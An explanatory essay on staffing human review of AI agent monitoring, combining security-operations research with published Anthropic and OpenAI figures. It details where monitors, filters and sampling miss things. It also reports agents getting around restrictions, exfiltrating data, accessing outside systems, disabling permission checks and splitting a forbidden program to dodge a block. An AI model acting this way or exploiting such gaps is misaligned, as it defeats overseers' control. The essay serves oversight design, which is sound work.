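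Faster reviewing reduces the number of people needed, but an employer also has to allow time for follow-up investigations. At Corp-I's limit of three minutes per alert, which covered only the first look, eight people could get through the 4,000 flags. If 2% of those flags led to a two-hour investigation, the company would need six more people. Some findings take far longer than two hours. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says that staff decide case by case how much effort a strange behaviour deserves, and gives a task force on reward hacking (models gaming the measure that scores them) as an example of a well-staffed response.

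Ten dangerous actions in a million is a made-up rate, but the few published figures suggest that it is not absurd. hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises results from Anthropic's monitoring of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model got around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its responses, or 100 in a million, and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002%, or two in a million. These figures include only what the monitoring caught.

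A review of cybersecurity tests gives a higher rate. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Lowenstein's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, an alert from a law firm, reports that the company found six affected runs, from three incidents of unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. That is about one run in 23,500. Each run contains many actions, so the rate per action is lower. The models were also working without their usual cyber safeguards on tasks that reward persistence, so ordinary office agents should misbehave less often.

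The 27 reviewers could also be too many. The calculation treats each flag as a separate job, but an agent that keeps retrying a forbidden command may set off the monitor a dozen times in one session, and a reviewer can settle all those flags by reading the record once. Anthropic's error rates may also not hold for another company's actions. A company can best replace these guesses by running the monitor for a few weeks before hiring, counting the sessions it flags and timing people reviewing a sample.

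### How long a flag waits

A weekly total can hide long delays, because flags don't arrive evenly. Delay matters a great deal if the agent is waiting for approval, or is still running and could do more damage, but hardly matters if the agent has finished and somebody can still undo its work.

Call centres have the same problem, and many use the Erlang C formula to decide how many people to put on a shift. The Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang developed it for telephone exchanges in the 1910s. The formula needs the workload, a, which is the number of flags arriving per hour multiplied by the hours each one takes. With n reviewers on duty, and n greater than a, the calculation has three steps:

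B = (aⁿ ÷ n!) × n ÷ (n − a)

chance that a flag has to wait = B ÷ [1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)! + B]

chance that it waits longer than time t = chance that it has to wait × e^(−(n − a)t/s)

Here, s is the average time a reviewer spends on a flag, e is about 2.718, and n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

Suppose six flags arrive in an average hour and each takes 20 minutes to review. The workload is 6 × ⅓ = 2 hours of review per hour, so two reviewers would have to work without a pause just to keep up. In practice they would fall behind, because they could not use quiet spells to review flags that had not yet arrived, and the backlog would tend to grow without limit.

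With three reviewers, B is 4 and the chance of waiting is 4 ÷ 9, or 44%. The exponential term for a half-hour wait is e^−1.5, or 0.22, so about 10% of flags wait longer than half an hour. With four reviewers, the chance of waiting falls to 17% and the exponential term to 0.05, so fewer than 1% of flags wait that long.

Removing one of the four reviewers would make waits of more than half an hour over ten times as common. If arrivals then rose from six flags an hour to eight, 48% of flags would wait that long. A manager under pressure to save money will still notice that four people with this workload spend only half their time examining flags, which makes the fourth look like a waste.

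Erlang's formula assumes that flags arrive independently, which is optimistic for agents. A faulty instruction copied to 200 agents could produce 200 flags within minutes, and an attacker might deliberately trigger a rush of flags to hide one action. The formula also assumes that reviewers take flags in order of arrival. If a team reviews the most severe flags first, those will wait less, but the others will wait longer.

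The wait for a reviewer comes on top of the time the monitor takes. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews an interaction within 30 minutes of its completion, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). A flag from a monitor like that could join the queue half an hour after the interaction ended. A company worried about fast, irreversible damage gains little from a fourth reviewer if its monitor takes that long.

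When flags arrive faster than people can examine them, an employer needs another way to deal with the backlog. Corp-II's software closed old low-severity tickets. Anthropic dealt with a backlog more openly in spring 2026, when its teams were producing practice environments for training models faster than it could vet them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that a person had to judge each flagged environment, and that problems began to arise faster than the company could filter or fix them. In April it froze all changes to these environments for about a month while staff rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10% of those in use and reinstated them only after somebody had fixed them. Few companies will want to halt their agents for a month, but an employer should decide in advance what it will pause if reviewers fall behind.

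### Covering nights and weekends

The queueing example needs three or four reviewers on duty at all times, and filling each of those positions around the clock takes several people. Four people on 40-hour weeks cover only 160 of the week's 168 hours, even if none of them takes a day off. If each person loses seven weeks a year to holidays, illness and training, they work about 1,800 of the year's 8,760 hours, so each position needs 4.9 people. Keeping three reviewers on duty therefore takes about 15 employees, and a fourth raises the total to about 20.

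Overlap at shift changes adds a little more to the requirement. With three eight-hour shifts a day and half an hour of overlap at each change, a seat needs 5.2 people instead of 4.9, which is about one extra employee for a team with four seats. Longer shifts can add more. Three ten-hour shifts a day, like Corp-I's, overlap by two hours at each change, which raises the requirement to about six people per seat.

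Some overlap between shifts is worthwhile because SOC staff pass on much of what they know in person. A reviewer finishing a shift may have read half of a long transcript, paused an agent or asked its user a question that nobody has answered yet. An agent's session can outlast a shift, and if the outgoing reviewer leaves only a one-line note, the next one has to reread the transcript from the start. An estimate based on how long one uninterrupted person takes will leave out this repeated reading.

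A large team can cover nights with almost no extra staff. If the 4,000 flags in the first example are spread evenly over the week, about 24 arrive each hour. At ten minutes per flag, five reviewers on duty could handle them, with about 3% of flags waiting more than half an hour. Keeping five seats filled around the clock takes about 25 people, which is close to the 27 the company already needed for the reading alone. A company with three flags a day still needs five people to keep one seat filled, and they would spend nearly all their time waiting.

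Small companies should usually set up their agents so that a flag can wait until morning. The classifier that Anthropic added to its testing environments after the July incidents works this way. When it detects an attempt to break out of the environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, so the agent can't carry on while the alert goes unanswered. Stopping an agent can also do damage, since a half-finished database migration may be worse than a completed one. An on-call rota may be enough for a company that can stop its agents safely. Otherwise, the company should either pay for overnight reviewers or not run those agents overnight.

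### What Anthropic and OpenAI staff for

The two companies that have published figures have far fewer reviewers than these calculations suggest. They use software to reduce the flags to a number that a few people can read.

In February 2026 Anthropic was running a monitor on at least 10% of the file edits and shell commands that Claude Code made for more than 90% of its employees. The monitor raised about 10,000 positives a week. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would have occupied 67 people. Instead, a second model removed common kinds of false positive and summarised the remaining transcripts. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. At ten minutes each, the full transcripts would take less than half a day.

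By August the number of full transcripts had risen to about 50 a week. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's account of the new system, which has two monitors. One checks only the model's responses, and the other also checks the prompts. How much each one checks depends on where the traffic comes from.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
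|---|---|---|
| Responses with written reasoning, from the most common agent software | Response | All |
| Other responses with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Response | 5% |
| Steps that might have an important effect, from the most common coding agents | Prompt and response | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and response | 0.2% |
| An extra sample of all traffic | Prompt and response | 0.02%, not consistently |

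The second monitor also checks everything that the first one flags. According to a commentary on the same document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the second monitor checks roughly half of the text from agent software at some point. The system does not cover some kinds of work other than coding, although the company logs most of that traffic. These rates are for mid-July. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had since extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its leading models.

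OpenAI relies much less on sampling. IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that the company's monitor covered more than 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, missing mainly custom or local setups. Over five months the monitor examined tens of millions of agent records. It rated about 1,000 conversations as moderately severe, many of them deliberate tests by OpenAI's own staff, and gave no real conversation the highest rating. The company's safety oversight and security investigation teams received these 1,000 conversations, or about 46 a week. Two people could review that many even if each conversation took an hour.

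Two companies with very different coverage both had about 50 cases a week for people to read. Neither has explained how it arrived at that number, and the match may be a coincidence. But if a company sets its filter to produce as many flags as its existing staff can read, its staffing determines how much danger it notices. It would be better to decide first how many dangerous actions it can tolerate missing, and then work out how many reviewers that requires.

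Having few reviewers has two advantages. A researcher who reads 20 well-chosen transcripts closely will probably learn more than 67 people who open 10,000 and find nothing in nearly all of them, especially since people tend to overlook rare targets. Having few reviewers also protects employees' privacy, because nobody reads most of their conversations. Whether this is safe depends on what the software removes before anyone reads the transcripts.

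### What filters and samples leave unseen

According to thezvi, Anthropic's second-stage filter reduces false positives by a factor of about 185, enough to turn February's 10,000 positives into 54. In two cases, however, it also discarded most of the true positives. Anthropic had tested its monitor by February but not the filter, so for a time it could not have known how many real cases the filter was discarding.

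thezvi argues that such losses are probably tolerable if they are close to random, because a behaviour that recurs will eventually get through. Losses that follow a pattern are more worrying, since one kind of misconduct might then never reach a person. The summaries create a similar risk. A reviewer who reads a summary can only question what the summarising model chose to mention.

Losses compound from one stage to the next. Suppose a monitor checks a random quarter of actions and catches 83% of the dangerous ones among them, and the filter then keeps half of those. The chance that a dangerous action reaches a reviewer is 0.25 × 0.83 × 0.5, or about 10%. Hiring more reviewers would not improve that figure, because the other 90% never enter their queue.

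Low sampling rates work only for behaviour that happens often. If a monitor checks each event with probability q, the chance that it checks at least one of k dangerous events is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. At a rate of 25%, the monitor has a 94% chance of checking at least one of ten dangerous events. At 0.2%, the chance is 2%, and it would take about 350 dangerous events before the monitor was more likely than not to check one. At 0.02%, it would take about 3,500.

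This weakness has already shown up in practice. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all took place in traffic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. It watched some high-risk tests live, but for most it only ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It found the six affected runs because OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, which prompted Anthropic to go back and look.

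Random sampling at least lets a company estimate how many problems it missed. A company that checks 0.2% of events at random and finds three problems can estimate that there were about 1,500 in total, with a wide margin of error. It can't make any such estimate for agents that the monitor never samples. thezvi quotes Anthropic as saying that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in the monitor's coverage. He suggests giving every output a small random chance of inspection, however harmless it seems. This would add little work, because sampling even a million extra actions a week at 0.2% would add only 2,000 software checks and, at a 0.4% false-positive rate, about eight false alarms.

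Anthropic's August report describes what can happen in an exempt area. An employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions that nobody had revisited led the agent to start other agents with permission checks switched off. The monitoring did not cover these agents either. One of them deleted many jobs on the cluster, and Anthropic discovered the agents only because of the damage.

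The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very probably have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks, and it is building others to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weak safeguards. When the report appeared, monitoring still did not cover every employee or all activity on the sensitive clusters. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) had already listed better coverage as one of the company's aims.

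Neither 27 nor 570 reviewers would have noticed those agents, because the reviewers would have received no flags about them. A SOC without a full inventory of its equipment has the same problem, and it is probably worse with agents, since an employee can start one in seconds and that agent can start others. An employer should therefore list which agents are running, and which of them the monitor covers, before working out how many reviewers it needs. The headcount should also include the hours spent keeping that list up to date.

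## Handling false alarms

SOC researchers disagree about how much false positives matter. Kokulu and colleagues write in their introduction that none of their 18 interviewees considered them a major issue. In their detailed results, one analyst and two managers complained of a high rate, while the other 15 said it was not a major problem. Three years later, a lead analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that 99% of the alarms at one SOC were false positives, and that staff still had to look at them. The figure in that paper's title is therefore one person's estimate, but other analysts had the same complaint. Of the 20 survey respondents, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and only two disagreed.

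Some of the disagreement may come from how SOCs cope with false positives. Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 people who write or manage detection rules for *Alert Alchemy*, and 16 of them judged a rule partly by how many false positives it produced. The researchers suggest that SOCs may fit their workload to their staff. One SOC could process around 300 alerts a day and received almost exactly that many. An analyst in such a SOC could truthfully say that false positives were under control, because colleagues had already switched off the rules that would have produced more alerts than the team could handle.

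### False alarms and benign triggers

Another explanation, from Alahmadi and colleagues, is that "false positive" covers two different things. One is the false alarm, in which the event the alert describes never happened. For example, one SOC had a customer that sold a product called a drop table, apparently a folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale set off the alarm for SQL injection, an attack that smuggles commands into a database.

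A benign trigger is an alert about an event that did happen but is legitimate in that organisation. The same SOC received a large number of alerts about outdated versions of Java with known security holes. The alerts were all correct, but many companies have old software that they cannot easily replace, and they have decided to accept the risk.

An engineer can fix a false alarm by writing a better rule, but the Java rule already works. Only somebody who knows what the company has decided can dismiss its alert. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the notorious 99% were benign triggers, though they base this on what a few experienced people told them rather than on a count. If they are right, that would explain why their survey respondents complained about false positives but were undecided on whether intrusion detection systems were inadequate.

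### How an analyst reaches a verdict

According to the interviews, all seven SOCs follow a similar process. When a rule raises an alarm, as at Corp-I, the analyst first tries to find out why it matched. Vendors of commercial tools often provide only a one-sentence description and keep the logic secret, so the analyst may have to read the raw network traffic, which is impossible if it is encrypted. The analyst then searches the logs to answer questions such as whether the activity is still going on and which programs were running on the machine.

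The analyst compares the answers with what they know about the network and the business. An alarm about an attack on Linux means little if the machine runs Windows. One team investigated a heavy flow of data from its customer to another company, then discovered that the customer had recently bought that company. The analyst can call the alarm true, false or benign only after checks like these. The team later reviews its alarms, sometimes with the customer, and adjusts the rules.

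Recent changes cause particular trouble. One SOC saw a huge amount of unusual network traffic and asked the networking team at the next desks, who didn't recognise it either. The traffic came from a new security tool that somebody had installed without telling either team.

The verdict also depends on who employs the analyst. An outside provider sees only the data that its customer agrees to share, and some government customers classify their network diagrams so highly that the analyst may never see them. Providers also worry about fines and about looking incompetent, so their analysts tend to report anything doubtful. An analyst at an in-house SOC can ask the manager in person. A dedicated team that reviews other people's agents is more like an outside provider, and will probably also be tempted to send every doubtful flag to the user.

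### A count of alerts at a supercomputing centre

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues provide the count missing from the interviews. They worked with the nine-person SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where the network monitor raised 115.6 million alerts between April 2018 and July 2022. The researchers also had reports on 227 successful attacks dating back to 2002. Only 11 of those attacks fall within the period of the alerts, so dividing one total by the other would be meaningless.

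The researchers sorted alerts by cause only for the last 20 months, from December 2020.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Failed attacks | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

These figures support Alahmadi and colleagues, though less firmly than they seem to. About 2.6 million of the benign triggers were notices that logging had failed, unrelated to attacks. Without them, the benign share would be closer to a third. The breakdown has no row for false alarms, so any that occurred are among the unknowns.

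The 1,114 alerts from successful attacks came from only three incidents. One produced 1,101 alerts and another 12. The third, in which somebody used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, produced a single alert on a day with almost 25,000. The SOC caught the mining only because it had written a rule after missing an earlier case.

Even insiders could not always recognise their own organisation's legitimate activity. The most persistent "attacker" in the records, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test its automatic blocking and had never documented. Two SOC analysts helped the researchers go through every category of alert, but nearly a quarter of the total remained unexplained.

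A SOC can ignore some malicious activity, including some failed attacks. Strangers scan the centre's machines all day, and a scan that finds nothing needs no response. A failed attempt by a company's own agent does need a response, because the agent will keep working with the same access.

### A correct alarm at Target

In late 2013, attackers broke into the network of the American retailer Target. They stole the financial and personal information of as many as 110 million customers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). Target had installed a $1.6 million malware detector from the security company FireEye some months earlier. Its team in Bangalore watched the company's computers day and night and reported anything suspicious to the SOC in Minneapolis.

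According to Bloomberg Businessweek's reconstruction, the attackers uploaded software on Saturday 30 November to carry card numbers out of the network. FireEye's tool detected it, and staff in Bangalore received the alert and notified staff in Minneapolis, who did not react. More alerts followed on 2 December, when the attackers installed another version. The attackers had not yet begun to send data out, according to the account quoted in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (Schneier, 2014). Target told Congress that its investigators went back to look only after the Department of Justice contacted the company in mid-December.

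Nobody has established why the staff in Minneapolis did not act on the alarm. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that they may have distrusted the new tool. The wording of the alert may also have contributed. ATM Marketplace reports that it had the generic label "malware.binary", but that details of the attackers' servers soon followed and the tool gave every alert its most urgent grade. Target told the Star Tribune that it had evaluated the activity, which suggests that somebody looked at the alarm and misjudged it.

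Whichever account is right, escalation did not lead to a good decision. The Bangalore team passed the case to people with more authority, who could drop it without anyone else noticing. A company that reviews agents can guard against this by requiring whoever receives an escalated flag to record a verdict by a deadline. If they miss the deadline, the case should go back to the sender or up to a manager.

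FireEye's tool could also have deleted the malware automatically, but two people who audited its performance said that Target's security team had turned this function off. The security chief of another company that used the tool called this "not unusual" (MPR News, *How Target blew the data breach*, 2014). Alahmadi and colleagues explain that most SOCs distrust their alarms too much to let software act on them, because a wrong decision could interrupt the business.

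Vermeer and colleagues found this reasoning in several organisations. A government SOC had recently stopped blocking suspicious traffic automatically, partly because false positives had cut off legitimate users. A shipping company let software block traffic under most of its rules, but set error-prone rules to only raise alerts.

Once staff switch off a tool's automatic response, any action depends on the person who reads the alert. Staff who distrust the tool will be inclined both to switch off its automatic response and to dismiss its alerts.

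The supercomputing centre let its software block traffic only when an alert matched a high-confidence pattern. This dealt with 45% of alerts in the later period, but by Yang and colleagues' figures, almost four in ten of those were benign triggers. Blocking benign traffic may be acceptable when it is a security company's test scan, but not when the block cuts off a hospital's database.

Automatic blocking is easier to justify for agents, because when Anthropic's monitor wrongly blocks an action, the agent can usually find another way to do the task. An employer should be more careful with responses that stop a long job halfway or withdraw an agent's passwords.

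### One force-push, three verdicts

Both kinds of false positive occur in agent oversight. IT Brief UK mentions that OpenAI's escalated conversations included staff tests. These were benign triggers, because the agents did what the monitor reported but the company had authorised the tests. A reviewer could not tell from the behaviour alone that a test was authorised, and would need a list of current tests or somebody to ask.

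Whether an agent's action is legitimate often depends on whether the user agreed to it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor treated a user's instruction as consent to more than it covered. In SOC terms, it mistook a true case for a benign trigger. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no solution whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

In the earlier example, a user tells an agent to "clean up the PR". A monitor might then report a force-push to a shared repository, the copy of a project where programmers push their work so that others can use it. A force-push replaces the history of that copy, even if this discards changes somebody else added.

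In a true case, an agent's force-push might remove two days of fixes that a colleague had added to the same branch (line of work), when the user had only wanted a tidier description. The reviewer should pause the agent, tell the colleague and help restore the fixes from another copy.

The alarm could also be false. The agent may have only added a line to the project's handbook warning people not to force-push, and the monitor flagged the wording. The reviewer can find out in a minute by checking which commands the agent ran, and can then report the fault to whoever maintains the monitor.

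The agent may have force-pushed, but only to the user's own branch, which nobody else uses. If the team expects programmers to tidy their history this way before merging, the alarm is a benign trigger, and the agent needs no correction.

The agent may have typed exactly the same command in the true case and the benign one. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to find out whose changes disappeared, what the team allows and what the user meant. The repository shows the first, but the reviewer may have to ask people about the other two. The user's answer is not always reliable, since someone whose agent has just deleted a colleague's work has a reason to say the instruction was clear.

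Reviewers should record which kind of false positive they found. If they mark both kinds as "false positive", their manager can't tell whether to repair the monitor or to write down what the organisation permits.

### When the same flag keeps coming back

A team that receives the same harmless flag every day can narrow the rule, give the monitor more context, suppress the whole category or put up with the extra work.

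Narrowing a rule can reduce false alarms, and all 17 of Vermeer and colleagues' interviewees wanted rules that were specific to a threat. But a very specific rule misses variations of that threat. A manager told Kokulu and colleagues that he could eliminate every false positive if they wanted, but would then miss some real attacks. *Ruling the Unruly*, a 2025 study of the rules at a commercial SOC, reports that specificity and coverage also affect how well software can filter the alerts afterwards.

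SOCs tend to narrow their rules too far because false alarms annoy staff every day, but nobody sees the attacks that narrow rules miss. Only three of the 17 interviewees named missed attacks as a main concern. One company tested new rules on the networks of several of its biggest customers. If a rule raised no alerts there, staff assumed it was probably well written, even though a rule that could never detect anything would also pass.

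In the force-push example, a team might narrow the rule to the project's main branch. This would remove most benign triggers but also miss the colleague's two days of fixes, which were on another branch. Before adopting a narrower rule, a team should run it on the true cases it has already found.

Giving the monitor context is a better remedy for benign triggers. Anthropic lets users tell its monitor which repositories, storage areas and internal services to trust, and which exceptions to make. By default, the monitor trusts only the repository the agent is working in. It blocks force-pushes that overwrite history but makes an exception for pushes to the session's working branch. That exception could let the agent overwrite work that a colleague has added to the branch.

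Lists of exceptions go out of date. Yang and colleagues found 384 internal addresses that had set off scanning alerts but were not on the SOC's list of known scanners. Some belonged to legitimate scanners that other departments had set up without properly informing the SOC. Each exception should therefore have an owner and an expiry date.

More context doesn't always help a monitor. When Anthropic also showed its monitor the agent's messages and tool results, the monitor did worse on real cases of overeager behaviour. The company thinks the extra length and the agent's own framing caused this. Facts about ownership and permission should come from the organisation's records, not from the agent's account.

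Suppression is quick and sometimes the only option. SOCs that buy their rules from a supplier can switch one off but can't usefully edit it, because the next update undoes the change. One analyst told Vermeer and colleagues that his team would turn off a rule that kept them awake at night. But a SOC that switched off the alarm in the folding-table case would also miss real attacks on the customer's database.

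An attack on the supercomputing centre in November 2021 shows the risk of suppressing a whole category of alerts. At 03:42 an attacker got into a database server through an account with no password, without triggering an alert. Two minutes later the server began to scan outside machines, which set off the first of 1,101 alerts. An analyst recognised the attack at 07:11 and cut the server off. Scans are the centre's most common source of noise, making up about 97% of the failed attacks it blocked. If the SOC had suppressed all scanning alerts, it would have lost its earliest warning. It could more safely have suppressed alerts about scans by outsiders and kept those about its own machines scanning others.

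Even that narrower rule would have suppressed some alerts worth keeping. The same attacker had scanned the centre on five days about a month earlier, and each scan had raised an alert. None of these alerts justified an investigation at the time, but they were useful later for working out how the attack began.

Combining similar alerts also loses information. The centre's monitor summarised many scans in one alert without listing the target machines. The researchers could identify a target for only about half of the 14.4 million alerts. They recovered many of the missing targets from connection logs, which the centre deletes after two years because of their size.

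A team can remove a flag from the reviewers' queue but should keep the full record behind it. Yang and colleagues found that all three successful attacks in the later period involved unusually rare combinations of alerts on one machine. Three attacks are too few to prove much, but software can't find such combinations if somebody has deleted the common alerts that belong to them. Suppression is also safer when it expires automatically, as it did at Corp-I, where analysts could silence a machine's alerts for a few hours.

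Finally, a team can accept the extra work. This makes sense for rare and severe dangers, and one of Vermeer and colleagues' interviewees would tolerate a 50% false-positive rate to catch clearly malicious behaviour early. But people who dismiss the same flag every day stop reading it properly. They are then suppressing it out of habit, while the company's records still show that somebody reviewed every case. If a manager can't remember when a category of flag last led to action, it is more honest to suppress it openly and have someone check a random sample.

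OpenAI's experience suggests that teams can also change whatever makes the agent misbehave. One of its agents got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, including splitting a forbidden program into small pieces so that no single step looked suspicious, before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged these workarounds and rewrote them. Similar incidents then became less frequent but did not stop.

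### When an agent can learn what people ignore

Attackers have long exploited what security staff expect to see. The luxury retailer Neiman Marcus reportedly missed 60,000 alerts after malware infected its systems. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Report says Target neglected initial data breach reports*, the attackers had given the malware a name similar to the company's payment software. Anyone who saw the name could easily mistake the alert for a benign trigger.

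An agent may itself discover what its monitor lets through, even without intending to deceive. If it keeps trying variations of a blocked command, it will eventually run one that the monitor allows, provided one exists. The reasons that Anthropic's monitor gives for its refusals could help a persistent agent find such a gap. The company limits this risk by instructing the agent not to work around a block and by stopping it after repeated refusals. For the most dangerous categories of action, an employer could end the session at the first refusal, though this would also stop some harmless jobs.

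According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's internal coding agents can inspect the documentation and code behind some of the company's safeguards. If a list of suppressed flags were kept in the same place, an agent could read it and learn which actions nobody checks. Companies should keep such lists where agents can't read or edit them. They should also keep reviewers' dismissals out of agents' training data, because a model rewarded for behaviour that passed review could learn what reviewers overlook.

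The evidence for deliberate evasion is thin. OpenAI reported no sign that its agents had motives beyond the task they were given, although it could not confidently measure how much its monitor missed in real use. Random checks of suppressed flags are worthwhile whether or not agents evade deliberately. They can reveal an agent that has learned to stay inside an ignored category, and they also catch the more ordinary problem of outdated exceptions.

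## Giving reviewers tools, information and authority

To judge the force-push described earlier, a reviewer had to find out whose changes had disappeared, what the team allowed and what the user had meant. Each answer takes seconds to find if it is on the reviewer's screen, but may take hours if another department has it. SOC analysts have often had to wait for such information, and the fieldworkers recorded how the waiting affected their work.

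### Tools that analysts could not use

When the composite analyst Adam finally gets an interesting alert, his search of a log server times out and his search for contact details in a database returns nothing. He has complained about the tool before, but his manager only told him to document the problem. Four of the people Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed, at two different SOCs, also named slow searches as a weakness of their SIEM systems.

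Sundaramurthy and colleagues explain that SOCs often choose tools because they satisfy compliance requirements, whether or not they help analysts. Even useful tools may go partly unused. The ticketing system at the university SOC had features that staff wanted but had not yet worked out how to activate. One manager told Kokulu and colleagues that most organisations buy new technology without the training for it.

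Analysts also had to collect information from many places. At Corp-I, new analysts spent part of their first day requesting access to the portals they needed for investigations. Sundaramurthy and colleagues report that an analyst there had to file a ticket with the networking team to find out who owned a machine. None of the SOCs in Kokulu and colleagues' study had a single interface for all its tools, and one analyst said having one would be a dream come true.

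Adam's habit of escalating makes sense for him, since his employer counts the events he closes and he assumes that the upper tier has the access he lacks. But the upper tier then receives cases that may need only a quick lookup, and Adam gets no practice at investigating.

SOCs have reasons to restrict access. One analyst in Kokulu and colleagues' study said that tiered SOCs limit what each tier can see because an analyst may make a mistake during escalation. Managers also tend to give only skilled analysts privileged access to user accounts. A company that reviews agents can avoid much of this conflict by granting permission to view things separately from permission to change them. Read-only access to logs, code and ownership records can't break anything, but it may expose confidential material, so the company should record what reviewers open.

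### The incident portal

The project's first fieldworker responded to malware alerts. For each one, he worked out when and where the event had happened by comparing records from separate systems, which together produced 70 gigabytes of logs a day. This took about ten minutes, and he handled at least 15 events a day, so he spent two to three hours a day on work that required intense concentration but no creativity.

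The researchers found that analysts spent more time gathering basic facts than interpreting them. They concluded that software should collect the facts about what happened, who was involved, when and where, so that analysts could concentrate on how and why. They and the analysts built a simple portal to do this. Scripts regularly collected the logs, extracted the useful details and stored them in a database. The portal matched the records and gave the analyst a completed ticket, including the name of the infected device's user. This cut the time per event from ten minutes to ten seconds, and the daily total for 15 events from two and a half hours to two and a half minutes.

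The SOC manager saw how easy the portal was to use and told the compliance analyst to handle malware alerts as well. This was not part of his job and he had no expertise in it. He also found the portal too technical, and Sundaramurthy and colleagues note that people do not readily admit this. The researchers redesigned the interface with him so that every analyst in the SOC could use it. Before the portal, only one analyst had responded to malware. The redesign let others share the work, and the compliance analyst gained a new skill.

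The portal worked at first because one of the people behind it had done the job by hand and knew which facts he had to look up every time. It did not work for its next user because nobody had designed it for him or expected the manager to reassign the work. Sundaramurthy, McHugh and colleagues, in *Turning Contradictions into Innovations* (2016), conclude that SOCs accept new technology only if it meets the spoken and unspoken requirements of analysts and managers. Somebody sitting beside the compliance analyst would have noticed his difficulty, which a questionnaire would probably have missed. A company that builds a review tool should therefore watch every kind of person who will use it, including the least technical, work through real flags.

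The portal is a single case reported by its own builders, but a commercial product ran into similar trouble. QRadar Advisor, an AI tool for SOC analysts, displayed each investigation as a graph of connected items. *Bringing the Security Analyst into the Loop* describes how researchers working on the product shadowed six analysts during a total of four days at two SOCs. Many analysts, especially the less experienced, could not interpret the graph and kept using tools they already trusted. They wanted to know basic facts, such as whether a machine had really connected to a malicious address, whether that machine was important and whether anyone had run the malware. The product team then reworked the graph to show what had actually happened. The team aimed to make first-level sorting five times as efficient, but this was a target, not a measured result.

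Better tools could save a similar amount of work in agent review. In the earlier staffing example, a company needed 27 reviewers to spend ten minutes on each of 4,000 weekly flags. If four of those minutes are spent looking up facts, a tool that fetches those facts would cut the number of reviewers to 16.

### Facts that nobody has recorded

A portal can only gather facts that somebody has recorded. In Kokulu and colleagues' interviews, five of the seven analysts who answered and six of the ten managers complained of low visibility, meaning that they lacked information about devices and networks. One manager at an outside provider had received alerts from devices that its agreement with the client did not cover.

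The causes were mostly organisational. IT departments did not tell security teams about changes, and administrators of smaller networks ignored the rules or failed to report new equipment. At one global company, people sometimes just installed routers to get their network working.

A participant at a university said that the lack of a complete list of devices had not been a problem. The university expected every student to bring at least four devices to class, so nobody could keep track of them all. When an incident occurred, the SOC looked for the person who had logged in on the machine.

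The same approach would suit agents, which employees can start and stop many times a day. Each agent should log in under its own identity, linked to a named employee. If it uses the employee's password, a reviewer may not be able to tell from the logs whether the person or the agent deleted a file, and will have to ask before starting the investigation.

### Five properties of a useful alarm

Alahmadi and colleagues drew up five properties an alarm should have from their interviewees' complaints. They had machine-learning security tools in mind and did not test whether alarms with these properties lead to better decisions. The list is still a good starting point for agent flags, because a reviewer who receives an unexplained flag about a stranger's work faces much the same difficulties.

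| Property | Meaning in a SOC | Requirement for an agent flag |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | The alarm detects a specific activity from signs that do not constantly change, and the tool learns from analysts' verdicts | Name one kind of behaviour, and send reviewers' verdicts to the people who maintain the monitor |
| Explainable | The analyst can understand why the tool raised the alarm and judge whether to trust it | Show the exact action, the rule it may have broken and the steps around it |
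| Analytical | The tool supports the analyst's own reasoning and questions | Let the reviewer search the full record and related sessions |
| Contextual | The alarm includes facts about the network and the business | Show the user's request, the resource's owner and what the organisation permits |
| Transferable | The organisation can adapt the tool to its own systems | Let each team add its own resources, rules and exceptions |

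To make its alarms more reliable, Corp-I sent alerts from each new source to a staging queue before allowing them into the main queue. Mostly second-level analysts worked out how to investigate these alerts and sometimes asked the engineers to add information. They cared more about whether a colleague could act on an alert than about the sensor's accuracy. A company could test each new monitor rule the same way, by having an experienced reviewer read its flags for a week or two before they go to other reviewers.

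For the sake of reliability, Alahmadi and colleagues recommend detectors for narrow kinds of behaviour, but they acknowledge that an attacker may evade a detector that depends on only a few signs. They suggest combining several narrow detectors. This would also help reviewers, who can see where to look more easily from a flag for "possible deletion of another person's work" than from one for "suspicious activity".

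An explanation of an alert has to include the evidence. One lead analyst said he needed to see the content a rule had matched, and a little of what came after it, to confirm an attack. For an agent, the equivalent is the flagged command with a few steps before and after it. The monitor's reasoning is useful too, but a reviewer should check it like any other claim.

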